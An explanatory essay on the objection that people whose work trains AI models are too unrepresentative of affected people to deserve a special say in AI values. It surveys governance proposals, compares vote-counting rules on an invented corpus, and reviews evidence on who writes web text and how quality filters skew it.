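# Are the authors of AI training data too unrepresentative to have a special say in AI values?

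## What the objection says

Developers train AI models on work that other people made, such as encyclopedia articles, forum posts, novels, news reports, software, photographs and drawings. Some researchers and artists think that the contributors, meaning the people and organisations behind this work, should have a say in the models' values. AI values are the standards that govern how a model behaves, including what it refuses, whom it defers to and how it treats contested questions. Contributor voice is a say that someone has because they contributed training data.

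One objection to giving people who contributed training data a special say in AI values is that they are unrepresentative of everyone whose interests a model's behaviour affects, including people who never use it. Contributors differ from this wider population in language, country, profession and politics, and a great many people in it contributed nothing.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has to decide how its model answers a mother who asks whether she should let her daughter marry outside the family's religion. Under one rule, the model explains what the family's own tradition teaches and suggests that she talk to a cleric. Under another, it stresses that the choice belongs to the daughter. Under a third, it lists considerations on both sides and declines to advise, which some parents would take as an answer in itself. The mother has never published anything. The daughter has the most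 at stake in the reply, though she may never open the app. The model learned how people discuss marriage from those who wrote about it, such as novelists, advice columnists, bloggers and strangers arguing on forums. Contributor voice would give these writers, but not the mother or daughter, a share in choosing the rule.

### Where a model's values come from

A language model is a statistical program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a developer runs the program on a vast body of text. The economist Kasy (2026) writes in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* that this text is now essentially the entire internet. The program predicts a word, compares its prediction with the word the author wrote, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce its errors. Pretraining continues until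 the predictions stop improving on passages the developer set aside.

During pretraining, a model picks up patterns in how people write about marriage, without anyone writing a rule about it. It also picks up patterns from the rest of the internet, and Kasy warns that a model with only this training is prone to produce genocidal propaganda and worse. Developers therefore train it further before they put it to use.

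That further work is post-training, in which the developer shapes the model's behaviour with chosen examples, ratings and written principles. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues describe two methods in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question and pick the one that better meets some criterion, such as helpfulness. The developer trains a second model on these choices to estimate which answers raters would prefer, then trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it. A model also judges pairs of answers by the principles, and the developer trains on those judgements much as it would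 on human ratings.

A rule for the mother's question could come from raters who keep choosing the answer that defers to the family, or from a written principle that puts individual choice first. Kasy says owners' values enter most explicitly in post-training. His example is Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk controls, which he says came to regularly produce far-right and antisemitic posts.

Values also enter AI systems through decisions other than the ratings and the principles. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) trace these decisions throughout development, including whether to build a system for a given use at all, which data to collect, how to label it and what to optimise. A small number of people typically make these choices. A proposal to give someone "a say in AI values" therefore needs to specify which decisions they would help make.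 An author might have a decent case for helping to decide which books go into pretraining but a much weaker one for helping to decide what the mother hears.

### What a say could amount to

Most contributors currently have no say at all. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, complain that the citizens who generated the training data have no input on its use. One participant interviewed for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) knew that developers were probably training on her data, but she had no say in the matter. Often the only recourse for people in her position is to stop using a service.

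Consultation would increase contributors' say the least. A developer would survey them or invite them to a meeting, but could ignore what they said.

*Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) describes the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative of artists that formed when a gallery dissolved in 2023. Its members vote every quarter to decide who looks after their shared archive. The artists control the archive and the terms on which work leaves it, but not a model that somebody trains on the work. Kasy also mentions liquid democracy, in which each person may vote on an issue or hand the vote to someone else, who may hand it on again.

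A narrow veto would let an author withdraw their own work. Even this is hard to honour after training because, as Perry and colleagues point out, developers can't simply delete a work from a trained model on request. A wide veto would let contributors collectively strike down a rule such as the one about marriage. This would give them power over other people's conversations, which has little to do with control of their own writing.

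A special say could also take the form of seats on a governing body. Chan and colleagues propose a national data trust whose trustees would control access to training data. They want the board to represent a diverse array of society's perspectives and to act for the public, so an author would have no stronger claim to a seat than anyone else. A contributor version would reserve seats for authors. Kasy's proposal, in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, is closer to giving contributors a voice. He would draw a small panel by lot so that it represents "all the data subjects", pay its members, give them time and expert advice, and let them make binding decisions about what an algorithm may do and what it should aim at. Data subjects are the people whom data describe, such as the workers on a gig platform or the users of a social network, whether or not they have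 written anything.

The objection gets stronger as a group is given more say. An unrepresentative group that a developer only consults can do limited damage and may tell the developer something useful, but its make-up matters a great deal if it has a binding vote on the marriage rule.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. Contributors differ from affected people in language, country, profession and ideology.
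2. Those differences extend to views on how AI should behave.
3. A say that people hold as contributors would move AI values toward those views.
4. Affected people have at least as strong a claim to a say as contributors have.

Therefore contributor voice wrongly privileges contributors.

No one appears to have published the whole argument in this form. Its parts come from separate debates about data, representation and control of AI, and some support stronger conclusions than others.

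Huang and Siddarth (2023) come closest to stating part of the objection, in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*. They warn that making companies pay individuals for their data would disproportionately benefit those who provide more of it and might push people to be "more online". They are discussing payment, but the same concern applies to votes. If people's say grows with their output, those who already publish most will have the most say. *Democratic Data*, DataEthics.eu's summary of work by the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, raises the related concern that socially advantaged groups may take part more when data is volunteered, and that the collection may then amplify inequality. Both points make premise 1 plausible, but neither source measures who the contributors are.

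Premise 2 needs its own evidence, because a demographically unrepresentative group can still hold typical opinions. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) surveyed a representative sample of the US public, along with samples of crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, including labelling data for AI) and AI practitioners. The practitioners rated responsible-AI values as less important than the public did and tended to prioritize different ones. The crowdworkers' priorities resembled the public's, so involvement in AI development doesn't by itself show that a group's values are unusual. Neither group consists of training-data authors, and the study covers only the United States, so it leaves open whether those authors' values differ from the public's.

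Premise 3 is a causal claim that depends on the form of the say and the method of counting votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters who rank three options. One standard counting method puts option A first, another B and a third C, all from the same ballots. If the options were three rules for answering the mother's question, the choice of method would determine what she hears. But every method uses only the ballots cast, and under contributor voice, contributors cast them. Premise 3 therefore roughly holds wherever the say is binding. Where the say is advisory, or contributors are a small bloc among many, their ballots may have very little effect.

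Support for premise 4 is widespread but tends to be partial. Conitzer and colleagues hold that developers would ideally consider the preferences of everyone an AI system will affect, though someone else might have to speak for small children, who cannot easily state theirs. Bachmann and colleagues use "stakeholders" for all affected actors, often the public at large. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?*, Laura Weidinger and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind similarly say that everyone the technology will affect should have a say in the principles that govern AI. These are arguments for including affected people, but they do not show that an author's claim is no stronger than a non-author's.

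Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, comes closer to the comparison. She imagines a company that collects data about tattoos from its users, and authorities who use the data to detain other people as suspected gang members. It would be strange to give the users a say in how the data is used and the detainees none. Viljoen is writing about data that describes people, not about works such as novels or software libraries, but premise 4 relies on the same gap between the people who supply data and the people affected by its use.

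The size of that gap depends on the product. Programmers wrote the code that trained coding assistants and are also their main users, so writers and users overlap heavily, though not completely. They overlap less for a general chatbot that answers questions about marriage in dozens of languages. LaCroix (2026) makes a parallel point about companies in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He distinguishes between those who create, deploy, use or profit from an AI system and those it affects, and expects the most consequential conflicts over values to arise where these two groups differ.

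The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the four premises, that contributors would get a say on top of what other affected people have, or in place of it. If everyone had an equal vote, authors included, nobody would be privileged. Unequal weight is also not always wrong. Bachmann and colleagues allow that different groups may deserve different weight at different stages of development, and want a democratic process to set those weights. An opponent of the objection could accept all four premises as generally true and still defend giving authors extra weight in choosing pretraining data. The word "wrongly" is easiest to defend for rules like the one about marriage, because writing online gives a person no obvious authority over someone else's family.

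### Two neighbouring claims

People often complain that unrepresentative training data makes models biased. A system trained on few examples of disabled people's lives may treat disabled people badly, and advocates, policymakers and developers commonly respond by calling for more data about them. Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026) describes that response and questions several of its assumptions. The objection to contributor voice is about who has authority over the model rather than what the model does, and either problem can exist without the other. If post-training removed every trace of the authors' slant from a model's answers, a vote confined to authors would still exclude the mother and daughter. A model could also remain badly slanted while a representative assembly set its rules, in which case only the bias complaint would apply.

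The objection also leaves open what else contributors deserve. A translator who loses commissions because clients use a model has a grievance, and premise 4 includes her because she is also an affected person. *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2024) points out that where models replace labour, contributors may feel the effects through the labour market even if they gain nothing from the technology and are never subject to its outputs. The objection is only that having her translations in the data does not entitle the translator to more of a say than other affected people.

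The objection leaves room for paying the illustrator. Paying her would affect the mother at most through the price of the app, but giving the illustrator a vote on the marriage rule might change what the mother hears. Payment can be based on how much someone contributed, or how much income they lost, without giving them power over anyone. A community that wrote an outsized share of the data may be owed more compensation for that reason, but the same outsized share makes it a poor stand-in for everybody else.

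Existing arrangements already separate payment from control. Perry and colleagues observe that an artist can keep her own files, earn money from her sales and still have no control over a model trained on her brushstrokes. Chan and colleagues propose a trust that would separate the two on purpose, with a share of model revenue going to a fund for artists while trustees negotiate on behalf of the public. Someone who accepts all four premises could consistently support that scheme, think its payments too small, or reject payment for unrelated reasons, as Huang and Siddarth do in part when they note how hard it is to trace public web data to an owner.

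Payment does not address the concern behind premise 4 either. If the company in Viljoen's example paid its users generously for their tattoo data, the users would be better off, but the authorities would still detain the same people.

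## Why contributing might earn a say, and how it would be counted

The case for giving contributors a say starts from the grievance that developers took their work without asking, sometimes used it to build products that compete with them, and kept the decisions about those products to themselves. Payment settles only part of that grievance.

Proponents give several grounds for giving contributors a say, and often mix them. Reciprocity is the idea that people who helped build something valuable should get something back. Consent means that nobody should use a person's work without permission. Leverage is the power to demand terms, which people have if they can withhold data that developers need. Some proponents also warn that authors who get nothing in return may stop publishing, and that the digital commons, the shared stock of public text, images and code, would then decay.

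None of the four proposals that follow would simply give every author in the pretraining data a vote on how a model behaves.

### Who would get a say, and over what

Chan and colleagues argue that a developer can ignore an individual author who threatens to withhold her writing, because a few data points make almost no difference to a model. Their public data trust would instead hold data in bulk. It would scrape the internet itself, license the data to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, and try to ensure that those developers trained on nothing else. Trustees could then set conditions on how developers release models, such as outside audits or limits on how fast customers can generate text. These conditions are closer to a say in AI values than royalties are, but they are still far from a rule for how an AI should answer the mother's question about marriage.

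Chan and colleagues appeal to justice, because a few companies capture the gains from many people's work, and to the health of the commons, because contributors who feel robbed may stop contributing. Neither argument will have any effect unless the data trust they propose has bargaining power, which is uncertain. To check whether a developer had used its data, the trust would plant secret pairs of inputs and replies in the data, then test whether the finished model gave the secret replies. They concede that there may be no known method that meets all their requirements. They also expect the trust to lose bargaining power if developers learn to train on text that models generate.

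Huang and Siddarth propose the most direct exchange of data for power. People who rate or correct a model's answers would get an ownership stake or governance rights in return. The stake might be something like shares, or it might be credits, an idea OpenAI's Sam Altman has expressed interest in. Users could also give feedback on a model's content filters, which would be a say over AI values in the ordinary sense. Experts could earn rights by supplying examples for fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The grounds for the exchange are reciprocity and the contributors' leverage, since good data of this kind is scarce.

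The blogger whose posts a developer scraped years ago gets nothing from this exchange. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of two fields that both struggle with who should control a shared system, gives a practical reason to leave such writers out. It argues that collecting meaningful input on the large volume of pretraining data is probably infeasible, so community governance matters more at later stages such as fine-tuning. But moving the say to post-training changes who has it. The mother could earn a share by rating the answer she received, while her daughter would have no share because she never opened the app.

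Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, calls his approach data dignity. He describes AI as a collaboration among the people who made the data, and wants to trace a model's output back to them. In an interview with UnHerd, he said that when an AI produces something really valuable, the people whose contributions were "particularly important" should get paid. This would reward the few whose work mattered most to a given output and leave out most people in the data. His case rests on reciprocity, and the reward is credit and money.

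Lanier's one suggestion that bears on values, in USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, is that developers could find ways to turn off the influence of data from "malicious, incompetent, or useless sources." He doesn't say who would decide which sources those are. For the mother's question, one reader might consider a strict religious advice column malicious, while another might trust it above everything else in the corpus. Whoever made that decision would have far more power over the model than a credited author.

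Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, come closest to giving authors power over what models do. They want journalists, researchers, artists and others to pool their work under trusted intermediaries, which would bargain with AI companies much as a union does with employers. The intermediaries would negotiate pay and reporting, as well as limits on what a company may do with the model it has trained.

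Their argument is mainly economic. Information costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price toward zero. Copyright, secrecy and public funding have partly made up for this. AI weakens those protections by making it easier to extract value from public information, and the largest gains go to whoever has the most capital to exploit it. Selling individually lowers the price further. *Data coalitions and escrow agents*, from RadicalxChange, where Prewitt works, describes a race to the bottom in which each owner expects someone else to sell, and so sells first and for less. A guild can refuse to sell piecemeal. Competition authorities might call that a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to declare such ventures lawful.

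Suppose a novelists' guild licensed its books on condition that the model never tells a daughter to obey her parents about marriage. If the developer needed the novels enough, it would agree, and the guild would have set the rule for every family that uses the app. Vincent and colleagues expect intermediaries to care about more than money, including their members' wellbeing and the survival of part of their culture. But the guild's duty would be to novelists. Leverage could win contributors a say, but it could just as easily win one for people who shouldn't have it. Whether contributors should have a say depends on reciprocity or consent.

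The reason contributors themselves give most clearly is consent. Almost all the creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) wanted companies to ask before training on their work. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* describes a "reluctant data contributor", who would withdraw if someone explained the use and offered a choice. One of them, Sabrina, moderates a platform that developers use as a source, and she stressed that continuing to work there doesn't mean she consents. These are small groups of interviewees, but there is little reason to think their basic wish to be asked is unusual.

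Perry and colleagues distinguish consent to training from control of the finished model. Their example is the Choral Data Trust of Serpentine, a London gallery. Fifteen UK choirs helped build a set of recordings for training and consented to that use, but they don't decide who may adapt the resulting model, on what terms it circulates or what happens to it after the exhibition closes. Giving them those decisions would be easy to defend, because the model is made from their voices and the decisions mostly concern what others do with those voices. A general chatbot draws on millions of authors and answers questions about other people's marriages, so an author's right to refuse the use of her own novel doesn't extend to deciding what the chatbot says.

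### From contributors to the public

Proponents often start with the people who contributed data but end up arguing for the public as a whole. Chan and colleagues, for example, start from the people who created the data, then propose trustees who act for the public. They connect the two by defining the digital commons as humanity's collective contribution, and by pointing to harms such as unemployment and a web full of unreliable text. These harms affect people whether or not they published anything. A bookkeeper who loses her job to a model has the same complaint as a programmer who loses his, even if only the programmer's work was in the data.

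This change partly avoids the objection. A board that represented the whole of society would have no reason to favour authors, and the mother and daughter would count as much as any novelist. But Chan and colleagues want a national trust in a country where much AI development takes place, such as the United States or the United Kingdom, because it needs a state's authority to do its job. A blogger in Nairobi would still supply text and a family in Lahore would still live with the model's answers, while the trustees reported to a legislature in Washington or London and paid royalties into national funds. The proposal doesn't bar other countries from setting up their own trusts, but a country with no large developers would struggle to make foreign ones comply. Chan and colleagues also intend the board to be diverse but leave its make-up for others to work out.

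The public can also decide on consent collectively. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, argue that asking each person separately often fails, because people don't read the notices, developers reuse old data for new purposes, and one person's data can reveal facts about others. Individual refusal can also make the data less representative, because people who install tools that reject all tracking probably differ from people who don't. Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies" of randomly selected people whose demographics are close to those of the wider population. Members would hear from different parties, deliberate, and decide whether to consent and on what conditions. One of the paper's two imagined cases is training generative AI.

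An assembly like that deals with the objection about representation, but it takes the decision away from the individual author. A photographer who would have refused the use of her work might learn that a panel of strangers had agreed for her. If she has a right to refuse because the work is hers, it isn't clear that a representative sample of the population can waive that right.

Vincent and colleagues also reach a wide public, but by counting more people as producers. The "big-tent" coalition they want includes consumers and geographic or religious communities, all of whom generate information that companies can use. Under this definition, the mother becomes a producer when she types her question. The objection is then much weaker, since few people fall outside the group, but so is the idea that contributing earns a special say. Proponents can either give everyone a say or keep the special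 claim and decide how to count contributions.

### Four ways to count the votes

An invented corpus shows how far the counting rules can diverge. Its 100,000 living authors wrote 10 billion tokens, the word fragments a model reads. Forum posters make up 90,000 of the authors and wrote 2 billion tokens, 8,000 journalists wrote 6 billion, and 2,000 novelists wrote 2 billion. The table gives each group's share of the vote, rounded to whole numbers.

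| Counting rule | Forum posters | Journalists | Novelists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per author | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| One vote per token | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Votes by measured influence on answers about marriage | 35% | 10% | 55% |
| Equal votes for authors of at least 50,000 tokens | 44% | 44% | 11% |

Suppose also that each group votes as a bloc on the mother's question. The forum posters want the model to stress the daughter's choice, the journalists want it to list considerations and decline to advise, and the novelists want it to explain the family's tradition. The posters win if each author gets one vote, the journalists win if votes are counted per token, and the novelists win if votes are weighted by influence. No group has a majority under the membership rule, and the mother and daughter have no vote under any of these rules.

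One vote per author best fits the argument from consent, because a developer that asked nobody's permission wronged the occasional poster and the novelist alike. It also gives someone who left a single comment the same say as someone who wrote ten novels. Because forums have accounts rather than verified people, a poster with five accounts would get five votes unless the organisers checked identities. Those checks would drive away some of the people with the most to say about marriage across religions, who post anonymously because their families might find out.

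Votes per token would reward the amount of work, which is one reading of reciprocity. The average journalist in the example has 750,000 votes and the average forum poster about 22,000, a ratio of 34 to 1. This is the clearest case of Huang and Siddarth's worry about people being "more online", and anyone with access to a language model could now generate millions of tokens to get more votes. The count is also less objective than it sounds. If a developer runs encyclopedia articles through training three times and forum posts once, someone has to decide whether to count each article's tokens once or three times. Some languages need more tokens than others for the same message, so the message would earn more votes in those languages. Sabrina, the moderator, would get no votes for keeping a forum readable, because removing bad posts adds no tokens.

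Votes could be weighted by measured influence, meaning how much each author's work changed the model's answers. In principle, a developer could retrain the model without a given author's work and compare the answers. Doing that for every author would cost far too much, so the rule would have to rely on estimates. Vincent and colleagues ask researchers for better estimates, to help data producers judge what their data is worth in a negotiation. UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), which summarises a talk by Lanier, describes a "provenance calculation" that would explain a model's behaviour by the relative influence of particular inputs. Neither proposes weighting votes by influence, but doing so is the natural extension of both.

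In the example, the novels make up a fifth of the tokens but account for over half the measured influence on answers about marriage, so each novelist has about 70 times the vote of a forum poster. If the question were about elections, the shares might be 80% for journalists, 15% for posters and 5% for novelists. That makes some sense, since novelists have no special claim over answers about voting. But each group's share of the vote then depends on the test questions, so whoever chooses them may have more influence than any voter.

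Overlap causes a different problem. If journalists and forum posters wrote much the same things about marriage, removing either group's text would change the model little, because it could learn the same patterns from the other. Both groups would score low even though removing both would change a great deal. The rule therefore favours unusual writing over common opinion, which is odd for a vote. The rule also counts bad influence. Developers use post-training partly to counteract propaganda in the pretraining data, and an influence rule would give the people who wrote that propaganda votes on how to correct it.

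Equal membership above a threshold is the closest of the four to how cooperatives work. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* describes an imagined future law under which members control data coalitions through direct or delegated votes and may leave for a rival coalition. In the invented corpus, all the journalists and novelists pass the threshold of 50,000 tokens, but only 8,000 of the forum posters do. That leaves 18,000 voters and excludes 82,000 people whose work the developer used. Posters and journalists have 8,000 votes each, so the novelists, who are 2% of the authors, can decide between them. If the threshold rose to 500,000 tokens, which every journalist and novelist in this example passes but no poster does, the journalists would hold 80% of the vote.

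A threshold makes most sense if contributors get a say in order to sustain the commons, because it favors the people who do most of the work to maintain it. It makes little sense if the reason is consent, since developers need permission to use a short post as much as a long one. Low turnout is another weakness. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that voter apathy is widespread in blockchain projects that let their communities vote, and that votes there are easy to buy. If one in ten of the 18,000 members took part, 901 votes would settle the marriage rule, and an advocacy group or a company could probably find that many.

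### Text that an organisation owns

So far, this section has assumed that journalists would cast their own votes. But news companies often own what their staff write, which raises the question of whether the journalist or the company should vote. The same question arises well beyond journalism, because organisations run many of the websites that developers scrape. One worker interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* said that in software, the employer owns the code.

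Suppose that owners cast the votes, and that four equal-sized companies own everything the 8,000 journalists wrote. With one vote per contributor, the companies have 4 votes against 92,000. Under the membership rule they have 4 out of 10,004, so the tie disappears and the forum posters win easily. If votes are counted by tokens, the companies keep the whole 60%, and any three of them have 45%, more than the posters and novelists combined. In all three cases the journalists have no vote, and a company that also sold licences to the developer might vote with its customer in mind.

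The reasons for giving contributors a say conflict when a company owns what a writer wrote. Consent and leverage favour the owner, who usually has the legal power to permit or refuse a use. Reciprocity favours the writer, though the company can reply that it paid for the reporting. Giving writers votes regardless of their contracts would protect them, but a developer would need records of who wrote what, including unsigned articles and pages that dozens of people edited.

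If votes followed ownership, contracts would soon change. Huang and Siddarth predict that, if developers had to pay for data, large rightsholders would rewrite their standard terms to acquire training rights in everything they commission. They would have the same reason to acquire votes. A freelance journalist who needed the work would sign, and a forum could add a similar clause to the terms its users accept without reading. The company that runs the forum might then vote in place of the 90,000 posters.

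Some text has no living author and no owner. Chan and colleagues count Project Gutenberg, a free library of more than 60,000 works including the *Analects* of Confucius, as part of the digital commons. Dead authors can't consent, bargain or stop publishing, so reciprocity is the only possible reason for a vote on their behalf, and nobody is left to receive anything in return. Leaving such works out of the count seems reasonable, but a model can still learn a good deal about marriage and family duty from them, and no contributor's vote would represent what it learned there.

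## Who wrote the text, code and images

Premise 1 of the objection holds that contributors aren't much like everybody else. If they were, it would matter little how anyone counted their votes. Researchers can partly check this premise, but only indirectly, because a scraped page seldom includes its author's name, let alone their nationality or job. They have to work from clues, such as the page's language, the ending of its web address or what its owner wrote under "about me".

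People are missing from a training corpus for three reasons. Some can't publish, because they have no internet connection or don't write. Many more can publish but never do. The mother who asked about her daughter's marriage can type a question to a chatbot but has had no reason to write for strangers. Finally, developers discard much of what they collect, partly with quality filters, which are programs that select pages for pretraining. Developers can change their filters but can't make people publish, so it matters which reason accounts for most of the skew.

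### Who can publish, and who does

Researchers know least about the people who can't publish, since those people leave no pages to count. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way*, argue that scraping the web leaves out people with little or no internet access, whom they put at 37% of the world's population. It also leaves out communities that find it hard to produce written text, and giving everyone a phone wouldn't bring them in. If elders pass on a tradition about marriage by word of mouth, it reaches a corpus only when somebody writes it down, and the contributor is then the person who wrote it, who may well be an outsider.

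Language is the easiest thing to measure about people who publish. According to W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, 49.6% of websites were in English in February 2026, with Spanish and German next at 6.0% each. These figures need some care, because German's share fell from 6.0% in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and then recovered. Changes in method probably explain some of that movement, since it is hard to believe that two thirds of German websites vanished and came back.

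Counting one language per site also leaves out the other languages on multilingual sites. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each. A hundred sites would then have about 160 language versions, and English would account for closer to a third of those than half. Even a third is far above the share of the world's people who grew up speaking English, about one in twenty.

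Developers train on crawls that cover only part of the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away, is a frequent source of pretraining text and publishes statistics about it. Common Crawl (2026) reported that its June 2026 crawl has 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledged that its data had always leaned towards English and asked speakers of other languages to send in sites it was missing. Common Crawl (2025) reported that 67 people had added about 4,700 addresses. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the effort is still tiny compared with a crawl of two billion pages.

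Some large languages barely appear. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* reports Common Crawl's counts for a later crawl in 2026. Software generated the report, and its headline total deserves little trust because the software found speaker numbers for only seven of the 122 languages listed. The page shares are more useful because they come from Common Crawl's own statistics. Gujarati, the first language of about 65 million people, had 0.0127% of pages, which would be about 270,000 pages in a crawl the size of June's, or one for every 250 or so native speakers. Amharic, with about 35 million native speakers, had 0.0046%.

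Gujarati speakers also write in English and Hindi, so the count of Gujarati pages understates how many Gujarati speakers contribute. Most languages have no count at all, because the program Common Crawl uses to label its pages recognises only 160 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

Training data in languages other than English is also unbalanced. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, breaks down FineWeb-2, a large collection of non-English web documents, by language. Russian, Mandarin, German, Spanish, Japanese and French make up 60% of the documents. Dutch has more than twice as many documents as Standard Arabic, although far more people read Arabic.

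Web addresses give a rough idea of where pages come from. In Common Crawl's *by year and continent* table, addresses with an African country ending have 0.61% of pages for 2026, up from 0.03% in 2009. The Czech Republic alone has 1.10%, and European endings together have 29.70%. North American endings have only 1.59% because American sites mostly use .com. This is a weakness of the measure, since .com and .net addresses hold 45% of all pages and don't show which continent a page comes from. A blogger in Nairobi with a .com address isn't counted in Africa's total either.

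### Ten million websites that describe their owners

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied web authors more directly, through what they say about themselves on their sites. The researchers took 24 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023 and kept the pages that a language detector scored as probably English. They then found 10.3 million websites with a page whose address contained "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio". From each site they took the self-description and one other page at random, as a sample of what the owner publishes.

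About three quarters of the sites, 7.7 million, belonged to organisations. When a site's address didn't show whether it belonged to an organisation or an individual, the team used a program trained to tell them apart by their use of pronouns and personal names. If every website had one vote on how a model should answer the mother, organisations such as businesses, clubs, churches and universities could outvote individuals by three to one.

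The team could assign a country to 6.5 million sites from place names on their "about" pages. Their hand checks suggest that about 91% of these labels are right. The United States had 3.0 million sites, or 46%, and the United Kingdom had 803,000, or 12%. India followed with 335,000, then Canada with 306,000 and Australia with 269,000.

Language doesn't explain all of the gap, although a sample of English sites naturally favours English-speaking countries. Nigeria, where English is the official language, has 30,000 sites in the sample and more than 200 million people. New Zealand has 78,000 sites and about five million people, which is roughly a hundred times as many sites per person.

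The team trained another program to pick out the roles that the 2.6 million individuals claimed for themselves, such as a job, a faith or a place in a family. It found at least one role on 78% of their pages, or about 2.0 million sites. Roles in arts, design, entertainment, sports or media appeared on 1.1 million of those sites, more than half. Production roles appeared on 620,000, community and social service roles on 452,000, computing and mathematics roles on 365,000, and education roles on 308,000.

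These groups overlap because pages that list any role list between five and six roles on average. "Designer" counts under both production and arts, so the 620,000 people in production aren't necessarily factory workers.

The most common single roles include artist, director, designer, photographer, teacher, writer and coach. These look like jobs where people need a website to find clients or an audience. Farmer, driver, cleaner and cook are not among the fifty most common roles. "Mother", "mom" and "wife" are on that list while "father" and "husband" are not, but this may reflect how people introduce themselves more than who runs websites.

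Lucy and colleagues deliberately didn't measure gender or race. People seldom state either on an "about" page, and a program that guessed would make mistakes about real people. Their sample covers only English sites with such a page. A forum has at most one, which describes the company or club that runs it, so the sample misses the thousands of people who post there. *AboutMe* represents people and organisations with their own English website well, but it leaves out a large part of the writing from which a model could learn how families argue about marriage.

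The evidence on who writes for the big shared sites is older, and *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) gathers some of it. Wikipedia had long had too few women editors, despite efforts to recruit them, and too few editors from rural areas. A relatively small number of editors had written most of the site. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the US population but 17% of newsroom staff. Reddit's users in 2016 were 71% male, 59% were between 18 and 29, and they leaned liberal. That profile is ten years old and a poor guide to who posts there now, but the figures show that a site open to everyone can still attract a narrow group of writers.

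### Whose pages survive filtering

Reddit's users have also unknowingly helped choose training data that they didn't write. To train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, OpenAI collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. Gururangan and colleagues examined an open copy of that collection and found that 1% of its web domains supplied 75% of the documents. British and American news sites such as the BBC and the *Guardian* were the largest sources.

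OpenAI automated this kind of choice for GPT-3, its 2020 model. It trained a program to distinguish Wikipedia articles, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, then favoured the web pages that most resembled the first group. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers were suitable because each school's address can be matched to census data about the people who live nearby.

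Scores were higher for papers from cities, from larger schools, and from areas with more graduates and more expensive houses. Each effect was small. With the other factors held constant, moving from a wholly rural county to a wholly urban one raised a paper's average score by about 7 points out of 100, and doubling local house prices raised it by 1 point. Together, the measured features explained 14% of the variation between schools. But the effects add up, because rich areas are often also urban and educated.

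A piece's subject and style could affect its score more than where its author lived. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by 5 points. The filter also scored unreliable news outlets about as highly as reliable ones, so it wasn't measuring accuracy. A parent's first-person account of a quarrel over a wedding would probably have scored lower than a news report on marriage law, whoever the parent was.

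The GPT-3 filter is now six years old and the writers were American teenagers, so the study is mostly useful as history. Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on their sample of websites, including ones that developers had used for GPT-3, Meta's LLaMA and DeepMind's Gopher. Six were quality filters and four checked whether a page was in English. Five of the quality filters scored pages by their similarity to a reference collection such as Wikipedia. The sixth applied Gopher's fixed rules, which discard a page if, for instance, it has fewer than 50 words or too much repeated text.

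Nine of the ten filters score each page, and developers choose their own cut-offs, so the team tried two. The strict cut-off kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, and the lenient one removed only the bottom tenth, or slightly less where many pages had the same score.

The filters removed some occupations' pages far more often than others'. Gopher's rules removed 42% of jewelry designers' pages and 38% of illustrators', but only 16% of counsellors'. Illustrators show their work more than they describe it, so their pages may have too few words to pass. Under the strict cut-off, a filter modelled on pages that Reddit users had linked to kept only 10% of all pages, but 43% of game developers' and 34% of software engineers'. A filter modelled on Wikipedia kept 33% of sopranos' pages. Under the lenient cut-off, the Wikipedia filter removed 20% of the pages of people who called themselves "momma",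 twice the average rate.

Such lists are easy to overinterpret. The strictest setting of one English-language filter kept 32% of pages by self-described Christians and 28% of atheists' pages, again compared with 10% overall. The Christian figure is therefore weak evidence of a religious bias that bears on the marriage question. People who explain their beliefs probably write in full English sentences, which the filter is more likely to keep.

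Social standing had less influence than subject. Five of the six quality filters slightly favoured pages from more prestigious occupations, but prestige accounted for at most about 5% of the differences between roles. Individuals' pages did better than organisations', although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can pay for editing. Gopher's rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'.

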